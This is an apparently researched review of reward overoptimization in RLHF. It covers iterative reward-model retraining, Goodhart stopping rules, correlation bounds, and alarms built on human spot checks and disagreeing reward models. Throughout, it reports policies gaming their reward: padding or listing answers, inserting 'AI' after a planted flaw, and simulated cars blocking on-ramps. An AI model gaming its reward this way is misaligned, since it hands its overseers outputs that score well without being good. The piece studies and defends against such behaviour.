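The design extends *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used a gold model to study a single round. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, trained to imitate good answers to instructions. At the start of each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The team used these labels to train a new reward model, which had 70 million parameters in some runs and 160 million in others, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

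The team ran nearly every version eight times with different random seeds, and one version four times. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, so eight runs took about 12 GPU-days.

The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001. At a distance of 200 nats, it took just 0.02 off the average score, so almost nothing kept the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

Wolf and colleagues varied three things between rounds:

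- The reward model learned from the newest 1,000 labels, from all the labels so far, or from a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round.
- The policy trained against the newest reward model, the average score of all the reward models so far, the lowest of their scores, or one model made by averaging their parameters.
- The policy started each round from the original model, from the last round's final policy, or from a blend of the last round's starting and final policies.

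### What each round added

The most reliable version kept all the labels and restarted the policy from the original model. The gap between its proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, and its policies earned higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. In the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each time kept positive scores at those distances, whichever labels the team used. (Zero isn't necessarily the original policy's score here, as it was in Gao's experiments.)

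Most versions gained little after the third round. Some slowing was likely, because even under Gao's logarithmic formula the fourth round adds only 42% as much as the second. Later rounds also added proportionally fewer labels. When the team kept all the labels, the second round doubled the total, but the fourth raised it by only a third. A company that began with 50,000 labels would have a much better first reward model, so its second round might add less than Wolf's did.

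Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version. The team compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not just the averages. In every round, the mismatch between them grew again once the policy had moved far enough. It grew fastest in the first round, and later reward models stayed reliable over a longer distance.

More rounds might not remove that limit. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it would produce the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining quickly approaches a stable model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can lead to a very different policy. A team therefore can't count on reaching a round after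 which it needs no more labels.

### Which labels to keep

Keeping all the labels worked best from the second round onward, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Every version collected 1,000 labels per round, so throwing away old labels saved only the compute needed to train on them.

The comparison partly separates the value of fresher labels from the value of more labels. Fourth-round policies using only the newest 1,000 labels did much better than first-round policies, which used 1,000 labels on the original policy's outputs, and that improvement came from fresher labels. Using 1,000 labels sampled from all four rounds did slightly better, and using all 4,000 did clearly better than the sample, so the number of labels mattered too. No version collected 4,000 labels on the original policy's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much a team would lose by buying them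 all at the start.

Old labels may also help for another reason. A policy that restarts passes through early behavior again, and the reward model has to score it correctly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that some learned rewards can't do this. They trained a simulated running robot on comparisons, froze the reward model and used it to train a new robot from scratch. When the first robot trained for longer between label collections, with the same total number of labels, it performed better but the new robot performed worse. The labels from the longest runs mostly covered good running, which probably left the reward model with too little information about how to reach that level. The effect was not clear in a simpler task.

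In the fourth round of Wolf's experiment, a quarter of all the labels came from the original policy, but none of the newest 1,000 did. This difference can't explain most of the benefit of keeping all the labels, because the fixed-size sample had the same proportion of early labels as the full set and was only slightly better than the newest 1,000.

Combining old reward models was less useful than combining old labels. With 70 million parameters, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, training on the average or lowest score improved a great deal and by the fourth round came close to keeping all the labels. But the policy's outputs then had to go through every reward model, which took more computing and memory. (Disagreement among reward models can also serve as a warning sign, but this experiment used them only to produce a score.)

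### Restarting or continuing the policy

When each round continued from the last policy, training overoptimized again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Another version sampled labels in the same way but restarted the policy, and it improved every round, so the method of choosing labels did not cause the failure.

Wolf and colleagues think the continued policies had lost variety, which would leave even a better reward model with few better answers to reward.

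Starting from a blend of policies worked better. Average gold scores rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model. But the worst runs still did not recover, and the average did not catch up with restarting. The team thinks the average might catch up after more rounds.

Restarting carries over only the labels, so the policy loses everything it learned in the previous round and has to learn it again from a better reward model. Restarting also limits how far the policy can improve, because the policy has only 6,000 steps in each round to move away from the original model.

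Pausing too late can do more harm if the next round continues from the current policy than if it restarts. Suppose the true reward peaks at step 3,000 and the team pauses at step 6,000. Either way, the team has wasted half the round's compute and will collect labels on poor outputs, though these labels can still teach the next reward model what to avoid. If the team continues, the next round also starts with a damaged policy, which new labels may not repair. A team that plans to continue therefore has more reason to pause early.

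The training run could also go back to a saved copy from near the peak. Wolf's team didn't test this, but it did emphasize the importance of early stopping for policies that don't restart. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends keeping the best policy from any round instead of automatically using the last. In its negotiation games, the value of the final deal showed which policy was best, without human labels.

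A policy can also go wrong early in training. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained to answer questions about charts usually exploited their reward near the start. Sometimes this caused a sudden collapse, and the models never recovered. The reward was a set of hand-written rules that still favored the bad behavior after the collapse, so these runs don't show whether a corrected reward could have helped.

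Continuing to train the same policy after each refit of the reward model can work under better conditions. Ackermann and colleagues did this when they reweighted old labels. On Reddit summaries, their largest policy (6.9 billion parameters) won 78.6% of comparisons after one refit and 79.8% after two, against 64.9% for ordinary training. For a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the second refit raised the win rate from 63.4% to 75.4%. Each result came from a single run.

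Their policies were probably in better condition at the start of each new stage. The first reward model was trained on about 278,000 labeled pairs instead of 1,000, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, which is 500 times Wolf's (though the scores may not be on the same scale). The penalty also kept the policy in each stage close to the one it started from. Wolf's result is therefore best read as a warning about continuing from a badly overoptimized policy, and it doesn't rule out continuing from one in good condition.

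### How long a round should last

Every round in Wolf's experiment lasted 6,000 steps, so the experiment can't show when to pause. Eight rounds of 3,000 steps might have worked better or worse than four of 6,000.

*AIPO* (2024) varied the number of rounds while holding the total amount of preference data constant. It used synthetic data and trained the policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. Splitting the data into more rounds improved performance but also made the policy exploit answer length more. The policy writes the answers for each new round, so a preference for long answers can grow from round to round.

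Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval gave the best gold scores. They suspect this is because of the value function, the part of the training program that estimates how much reward to expect. It restarts with each new reward model and its estimates are poor at first, so with frequent refits, more of the training relies on poor estimates. If so, pausing can hurt training even when labels are free and immediate. They did only one run per interval and added no new labels, so a team whose refits use new information might still do better with shorter rounds.

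For a policy that restarts, the length of the new run also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards and then used them to train new policies. Most did well even with extra training, but on a glucose-monitoring task, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps used to repair the reward.

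### Tests with larger models

The closest test on a larger policy used the most reliable method from Wolf's experiment, keeping all the labels and restarting each round. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 as the labeler. They first gave the model a flaw, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. The labeler chose the good answers for their quality, but the reward model also learned to favor "AI". In the first round, the share of answers containing it rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

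The second and third rounds did no better. The habit spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, but the policy's win rate also improved more slowly. By then both answers in most new pairs mentioned "AI", so the labels no longer favored the word.

Keeping all the labels gave the reward model more to learn from, but it probably slowed this correction because it also preserved any misleading pattern in the old labels. In the first set of 5,120 pairs, 41% had the word only in the preferred answer. Each later round added 2,560 pairs. Even if none of the new pairs had this pattern, the share would still be 27% in the second round and 14% in the fifth.

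*Iterative Policy Optimization* also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for four rounds. The policy improved over several rounds in most games and did not collapse, though later rounds sometimes brought no gain or a slight decline. Wolf's team saw a similar flattening, but here the reward came from the outcome of each game, so the cause may be different. Once the players nearly always reached an agreement, they had less room to improve.

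Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) report in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that frequent rounds can even reinforce a reward model's errors. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the reward model will next be trained on the policy's outputs. In a small simulation with a known true reward, the reward model learned from new feedback after every 15 policy updates, training on only the latest 50 examples. The policy still drifted away from the best behavior after first moving toward it. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often helped substantially.

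The researchers then tested a correction that accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. The corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties, or 63% when the correction could also use the simulated labeler's preferences. The comparison covered only the final policies, so it doesn't show that the ordinary one got worse from round to round.

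## A stopping rule that says when to ask

Every round in the four-round simulation had the same length, whether or not the reward model was still reliable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a pause point that depends on the run. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.) They prove that a team can tell which training steps are safe if it knows how far the proxy reward might differ from the true reward. At the first unsafe step, the team can stop or ask for labels. A limit on KL divergence depends only on how far the policy has moved, while this rule also depends on how much proxy reward each step still adds.

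### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The argument describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of numbers that shows how often the policy takes each action in each state (a situation it can be in). For state $s$ and action $a$, the number is

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. To get a policy's total reward, multiply each number by the reward for that state and action, then add up the results.

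Every policy is then a point in space, and every reward is the direction in which its total rises fastest. The points fill a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Karwowski and colleagues project each reward onto the space of this shape, which removes any part that a change of policy can't affect. The angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward measures how much they disagree. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. The rule needs an upper bound on this angle, $\theta$.

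In an invented example, a chatbot has three possible answers to one question. Its occupancy measure is the probability of each answer, so its possible policies form a triangle. The proxy slightly overrates padded answers.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 2 |
| Padded | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −3 |

The angle between these two rewards is about 22°.

### Why the true reward can turn down

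Karwowski and colleagues expect most training to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Suppose the chatbot starts in the middle of the triangle, giving each answer a third of the time. Training makes wrong answers rarer and the other two answers more common, so the true reward rises along with the proxy. The true reward must rise on this first stretch whenever the angle is below 90°.

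The first stretch ends when the probability of a wrong answer reaches zero and can't fall further. The policy is then on an edge of the triangle, with 44% careful answers and 56% padded ones, and its true reward has risen from 0 to 1.44. The proxy can now rise only if the policy moves along this edge, replacing careful answers with padded ones. As it does, the proxy rises from 1.56 to 2, while the true reward falls from 1.44 to 1.

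The proxy did not become less accurate after the turn. At first, eliminating wrong answers helped more than the proxy's error about the other two answers hurt. Once the wrong answers were gone, no further gain offset that error.

In larger problems the path can turn many times. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so each turn takes the policy further from the proxy's direction and makes a decline in the true reward more likely. A turn can cause a decline only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face the path has hit.

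### The rule and its guarantee

Suppose the next step would change policy $A$ into policy $B$, moving at an angle $\alpha$ to the proxy's direction. The true reward could be up to $\theta$ further away, at an angle of $\alpha + \theta$ to the step. If that sum is more than 90°, the step would lower at least one possible true reward. This is the case exactly when

$$\frac{J_1(B) - J_1(A)}{\lVert \eta^B - \eta^A \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

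The left side is the gain in proxy reward $J_1$ divided by the distance between the two policies. On the right, $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the size of the projected proxy. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies this inequality. (The paper's printed pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, but its theorem gives the version here.)

In the triangle, the projected proxy has a size of 3.74 and the sine of 22° is 0.37, so the threshold is about 1.39. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit of distance, well above the threshold. Moving along the edge would gain only 0.71, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks.

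Stopping at the turn also gives the highest guaranteed minimum on the path. Up to the turn, every true reward within 22° of the proxy has been rising. The next stretch would lower one of those that has gained least, so every later point has a lower guaranteed minimum. Karwowski and colleagues state this result for all paths along which the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling. It may not hold on a path with several turns, because the next step may not lower the true reward that has gained least so far, and continuing could then still raise the minimum. On any path, though, no step that passes the test can lower the true reward if $\theta$ is correct.

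The guarantee can mean stopping too early, because the true reward might be on the other side of the proxy. In the triangle, a true reward of −0.14 for careful answers, 2.71 for padded ones and −2.57 for wrong ones is also 22° from the proxy. If that were the true reward, continuing along the edge would have raised it from 1.44 to 2.71. We can't tell from the proxy's scores which case applies, but we could tell from labels comparing careful with padded answers. We can therefore use the rejected step to choose what to ask about, namely the outputs that it would make more or less common.

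### From stopping to asking

If the projected proxy has size 1 and $\theta$ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5. Steps that gain 0.9 and 0.7 per unit of distance pass, but a third step that would gain 0.4 does not, so the team pauses to collect labels. If the labels reduce $\theta$ to 15°, the threshold falls to 0.26, and training could resume because a gain of 0.4 would now pass.

The labels have also changed the proxy, so the team can't resume training just because 0.4 is more than 0.26. It first has to recompute the best next step and its gain. If the gain is now 0.3, training continues, but if it is 0.2, the team needs still better information.

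Karwowski and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts with a random policy, a random proxy and a bound of 90°, so the proxy could be almost useless. Whenever the next step fails the test, the algorithm calls an "oracle", an idealized source of information that returns a better proxy and a smaller bound. Otherwise the policy moves until it meets the next face, and the algorithm repeats the test.

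The paper proves that the algorithm reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests. The proof assumes that every bound the oracle returns is correct, that the bounds shrink toward zero, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that training follows steepest ascent exactly. The number of requests is finite because the shape has finitely many faces, so once the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small enough, the two never point in opposing directions along any face. The proof gives no estimate of how many labels this takes and does not include their price.

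The proof also appears to have a gap. The algorithm ends when no step can raise the proxy, which can happen while the bound is still above zero. At that point, a step that slightly lowers the proxy might still raise the true reward. A team using this method should therefore ask humans for feedback once more before accepting the final policy.

### Results in small environments

The researchers tested the stopping rule on 30,400 small simulated cases, but did not test the version that requests information. The problems included grids, branching trees, a walk along a cliff edge and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward and blended the two to make ten proxies at different angles from the true reward. They then trained policies to optimize each proxy with increasing strength.

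The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. This confirms the theorem, though the conditions were favorable because the researchers had created both rewards and could give the rule the correct angle.

Stopping early was expensive, however. The ranges below cover two training methods.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early |
|---|---|
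| Randomly generated | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Grids | 29–31% |
| Grids with a marked path | 41% |
| Cliff edge | 44% |

Results varied widely within each type. In the randomly generated environments, the median loss was about 0.1%, but the largest was nearly 100%. Most cases had no decline to prevent, so stopping could only reduce reward. Even where there was a decline, stopping seemed to help on average only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. This estimate comes from a line that fit the results loosely.

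Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits cases where avoiding a decline is essential. The reward lost by stopping early is a weaker argument against using the rule to time label requests, since a team that pauses and then resumes doesn't give up the remaining reward. The team would have to pay for labels and wait for them, however, often when nothing was about to go wrong. The rule identifies steps that could lower the true reward, but the team needs human checks and other data from the run to tell whether the true reward has actually fallen.

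### Estimating the angle for a large model

The paper suggests estimating $\theta$ from the learning method and the amount of training data, or by comparing the proxy with expert judgments. If scores are normally distributed, the proxy and the true reward rank a random pair of outputs the same way with probability $1 - \theta/180°$, which gives a rough idea of how accurate the reward model would have to be. They agree on 83% of pairs when $\theta$ is 30° and on 92% when it is 15°.

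That is a large improvement to expect from one batch of labels. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, going from 83% to 92% would take seven or eight doublings, or more than 100 times as many labels. Labelers' own mistakes lower measured accuracy, so the true agreement may be higher than measured, and on-policy labels may help more than this rate implies.

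A bigger obstacle is that the angle gives equal weight to every possible output. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers whose proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1. The projected proxy then has a size of about 32. Moving probability from one answer to another that scores 3 points higher gains only 2.1 per unit of distance, so this clear improvement passes the test only if $\theta$ is below about 4°. With a million possible answers, $\theta$ would have to be below about 0.12°. The rule has to be this strict because an error that is tiny on average over a million answers can still be large for the two being compared. A language model can write far more than a million texts, so under any realistic bound the rule would hardly ever let training continue.

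Karwowski and colleagues also wrote a forum post about the paper, under the same title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, and a reader raised a related objection there. The reader argued that Goodhart's law is about generalization rather than approximation, because the proxy works in familiar conditions and fails completely in new ones. The reader's example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The theorem does cover such a case, because a reward that pays for farmed snakes is at a large angle to one meant to get rid of them. But an estimate of the angle made before snake farms existed would be far too small, and the rule would let training continue. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as training with no rule.

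Another reader thought that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent. This matters less for the guarantee, since the test applies to any two policies, however training got from one to the other. The rise and fall in true reward doesn't require a straight path either. If the chatbot in the triangle is instead the best policy under a KL penalty, gradually weakening the penalty moves it along a curve, and its true reward still rises to about 1.26 before falling to 1. But computing the distance between two language models' occupancy measures is still impractical because it requires a separate number for every possible text.

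### Measuring agreement on familiar outputs

A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), replaces the angle with the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward, which is easier to measure. The correlation is taken on the outputs of a base policy, usually the one that training starts from. People tend to judge proxies this way in practice. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But training on it produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck.

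They prove that the true reward has improved on the base policy's whenever

$$\text{proxy gain} > \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The gain is in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy has moved. This closely resembles the angle rule. If $r$ is the cosine of an angle, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine, so a correlation of 0.87 gives the same factor of 0.5 as an angle of 30°. Unlike the angle rule, this one weights each output by how often the base policy produces it, so the vast number of texts it almost never produces no longer dominate the result.

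The guarantee still covers only short distances. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$. At a KL divergence of 1 nat and a correlation of 0.87, the proxy must have risen by at least 0.65 standard deviations for the guarantee to hold, which is plausible. At 6 nats, where OpenAI held some of its policies in 2019, the proxy would have to rise by at least 10 standard deviations. A team that paused whenever the guarantee stopped holding would pause long before most runs reach their peak.

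Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use the divergence as a penalty during training, not as a stopping rule. They tested it on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward. The true reward started at 16.37. It fell to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with theirs, slightly more than the 16.81 they got with an ordinary KL penalty. They reported results for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real team could not observe.

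Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They say there is no principled way to choose this correlation, but the choice mattered a lot in their simulation of a robot that waters tomatoes. The starting policy had a true reward of 5.96. Training with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.6 raised it to between 6.65 and 8.24. At 0.1, and at every setting from 0.7 up, it fell to about 1 or less.

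They suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of outputs for which the team has both rewards, and calculating the margin of error with a standard formula. This takes relatively few ratings. If 500 rated outputs show a correlation of 0.87, the 95% interval is about 0.85 to 0.89, which corresponds to angles between 27° and 32°. People would have to give numerical ratings instead of choosing between two outputs. The estimate would apply only to outputs like those in the sample, so the team would need a new sample after the policy changed.

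### Adding a price: Pandora's rule

Under the angle rule, the team must ask if any true reward within the bound could fall, however unlikely that reward is and however much the labels cost. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives a classical economic model of the decision to pay for information. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the probabilities of the reward's possible values and the price of opening it. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but can keep only the best reward she finds.

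Weitzman proved that Pandora needs only one number for each box, its reservation price. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price $z$ is the solution to

$$c = E[\max(x - z, 0)]$$

where $c$ is the price of opening the box and $x$ is the reward inside. If Pandora already had a reward of $z$, opening the box would be worth exactly what it cost. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

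The rule can favor an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with a probability of 20%, otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But omega has the higher reservation price (58.0 against 55.8, accounting for the delays), so the firm should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the firm doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still research alpha.

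The rule is useful for label requests because it compares the price of labels with the improvement they might bring. Suppose a batch of labels has a 20% chance of leading to a policy worth 4 units and otherwise leads to nothing useful. If the batch costs 0.5 units, its reservation price is $4 - 0.5/0.2 = 1.5$, so the team should buy it only if the current policy is worth less than 1.5. Like the firm with omega, a team may do well to check first for an unlikely problem that would be very valuable to fix. A team can also return to a saved policy, just as Pandora can take the best reward found so far.

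Other assumptions in Weitzman's model fit training runs badly. His boxes are independent, but labels on one kind of output change the reward model's scores for others. He expected the best strategy for related boxes to be very complicated. Opening a box also reveals its exact contents, whereas a batch of labels gives a noisy and partial answer. Finally, the boxes are all there from the start, so Pandora can rank them in advance, as the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, and only has to decide when to stop. In a training run, the policy keeps producing new outputs to ask about.

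The rule also fails when the number of boxes is limited. If the firm in Weitzman's example could research only one technology, it should choose alpha. A team whose contract provides six batches of labels has such a limit, so it can't rely on buying the batch with the highest reservation price each time.

Finally, a team can continue training without buying labels, whereas Pandora must open a box before she can take what is inside. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies a version in which the searcher may take one box unopened, which saves the opening fee but risks disappointing contents. The best opening order and stopping time can then differ from those in Weitzman's rule. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) adds that the best order for two boxes may depend on what a third one contained, so no fixed ranking is always best. However, the better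 of two strategies always achieves at least half of the best possible result: following Weitzman's rule, or taking the box with the highest expected value without opening any.

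## Warning signs during training: human spot checks and disagreeing reward models

Karwowski's rule is to pause whenever the true reward could fall, so a team using it may buy many labels it doesn't need. An alarm would pause training only when there is evidence that the true reward has begun to fall. It has to go off soon after the decline starts and rarely at other times, because each false alarm means collecting a round of labels and waiting for them. Human comparisons give the most direct evidence, but detecting a small decline takes many labels. Several other signals need no new labels, though they can miss a decline or appear only after it has begun.

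### Keeping a tally of human comparisons

Suppose people regularly compare answers from the current policy with answers from a fixed earlier one, and the current policy has been winning 60% of the time. If its answers get worse, this win rate will fall. Ziegler's team collected similar comparisons in 2019, but its program never used them to decide when to pause.

A fall in the win rate is hard to detect in a small sample. With 100 comparisons, 55 wins could reflect a real decline or just chance. A team that reacts to every bad batch will pause too often, but if it averages over the whole run, months of good results will hide a recent decline.

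Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It scores each label by how much better the label fits a decline than a healthy policy. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, the scores are:

- for a win, $\log(0.55/0.60) = -0.087$
- for a loss, $\log(0.45/0.40) = 0.118$

The team adds each score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) writes the rule in a form equivalent to

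$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of label $x_n$ before and after the fall. Starting from zero, two losses and a win take the total to 0.12, then 0.24, then 0.15. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold. While the policy is healthy, the average score is slightly negative, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the fall, the average is slightly positive and the total climbs. Because of the resets, a long record of good results can't cancel out recent bad ones.

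A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade-off in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, he measured false alarms by the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. He measured delay by the expected wait after a change in the worst case. If the average run before a false alarm is $\gamma$ labels, the shortest possible delay is approximately

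$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average score of a label after the change, which is also the KL divergence between the two sets of label probabilities. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: each label supplies $D$ nats of evidence on average, and the alarm needs $\ln \gamma$ nats.

With one false alarm per 10,000 labels, $\ln \gamma$ is 9.21. The formula then gives about 1,800 labels for a fall to 55%, where $D$ is 0.0051, and about 110 for a fall to 40%, where $D$ is 0.081.

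These are first-order estimates, which are accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ is enough to guarantee the chosen false-alarm rate. Here, that threshold is much higher than necessary. With a threshold of 9.21, an alarm for the fall to 55% would give a false alarm about once in two million labels. Lowering the threshold to just under 4 raises the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 labels, and the alarm detects the fall after about 590 labels on average.

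For the fall to 40%, wins and losses have scores of equal size, so the team can keep a running count. The team adds one for each loss and subtracts one for each win, but never lets the count go below zero. Setting the alarm to go off when the count reaches 16 gives a false alarm about every 9,800 labels and detects the fall after an average of 70 labels.

| Fall in win rate | Evidence per label (nats) | Labels needed, Lorden's formula | Labels needed, direct calculation |
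|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 57.5% | 0.0013 | 7,100 | 1,400 |
| 60% to 55% | 0.0051 | 1,800 | 590 |
| 60% to 50% | 0.020 | 450 | 210 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.081 | 110 | 70 |

On either calculation, catching a small decline takes many labels. At $0.50 each, 590 labels would cost only about $300. Time is a bigger problem, because collecting them at Skywork's pace would take about a day and a half to two days, and a run as short as Llama 2's could be over before the decline was detected.

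A team can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 labels, the alarm would detect the fall to 55% after about 240 labels. That rate is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a quick check by the researchers, but wasteful if it starts a full round of feedback.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the team knows both win rates. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers the case where the team knows only a range for each. Its solution is to build the alarm for the two rates in those ranges that are hardest to tell apart, and it derives a limit on the extra delay. In practice, a team can build the alarm for the smallest fall it cares about. An alarm built for a fall to 55% would detect a fall to 40% only about 40 labels later than one built for 40%.

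A rising win rate causes more trouble because a later decline can go undetected. If the policy improves until it wins 70% of comparisons and then drops to 62%, an alarm with a 60% baseline won't go off. The team could instead compare the policy with its best saved copy, so that a win rate below 50% would indicate a decline, but they would need enough labels to tell which copy was best.

The calculation also assumes a sudden fall. Gao's curves are nearly flat around the peak, so the start of a real decline produces very little evidence, and the delay after the peak would be longer than the table shows. The alarm would also not go off if labelers shared the reward model's bias, as they did with copied summaries in 2019.

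### When reward models disagree

A team can measure disagreement within an ensemble of reward models without collecting new labels. Models trained on the same comparisons should agree on familiar outputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so rising disagreement could show that the policy has moved beyond what the labels cover. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists two established uses of this signal: lowering the reward of uncertain outputs and choosing which outputs people should label. A team could also use it to decide when to pause training.

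Two studies from 2023 show how well such an alarm could work. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a team at the University of Cambridge trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the team reversed a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for 3,000 steps.

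When the policy trained on the average of the five scores, the variance among them nearly tripled during training with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with noisy ones. It started much higher with noisy labels, so a variance threshold from one project may not suit another. The team didn't test whether the variance rose before the gold score peaked.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and size. On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy. The largest ones for Reddit summaries, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But as a policy trained against one of them, the reward models agreed less and less about how to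 rank its outputs. They disagreed most when they came from different language models and the KL penalty was weak.

Ensembles built from several language models were also better at picking good outputs. In one test, the largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model compared their choices with the starting policy's summaries. The summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one language model and 90% for an ensemble built from five.

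Even the most varied ensembles did not end exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member rewarded:

- Chatbot answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but about half of the trained policy's were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
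- Those summaries also left out numbers.

Disagreement between reward models does not reveal such habits. The researchers explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the reward models can make the same mistake.

Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from an error they all share. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can lower it below 0.5. Disagreement between the models reflects only the half they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for trained policies. If the reward models are unbiased, the true reward approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Adding models doesn't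 correct flawed preferences that they all share.

Small disagreements between reward models may not indicate much about an output's quality. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's outputs, so disagreement there was almost unrelated to quality, but it was −0.70 on outputs designed to produce high disagreement. An alarm should therefore probably track the share of outputs with extreme disagreement rather than the average disagreement.

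An ensemble of reward models can require little extra computing. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put several scoring layers on one shared language model with 2 billion parameters, which added only 20,480 parameters to train. But reward models built from the same language model tend to overrate the same outputs, so such an ensemble would probably miss more errors than an ensemble built from separate models.

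### Distance from familiar outputs

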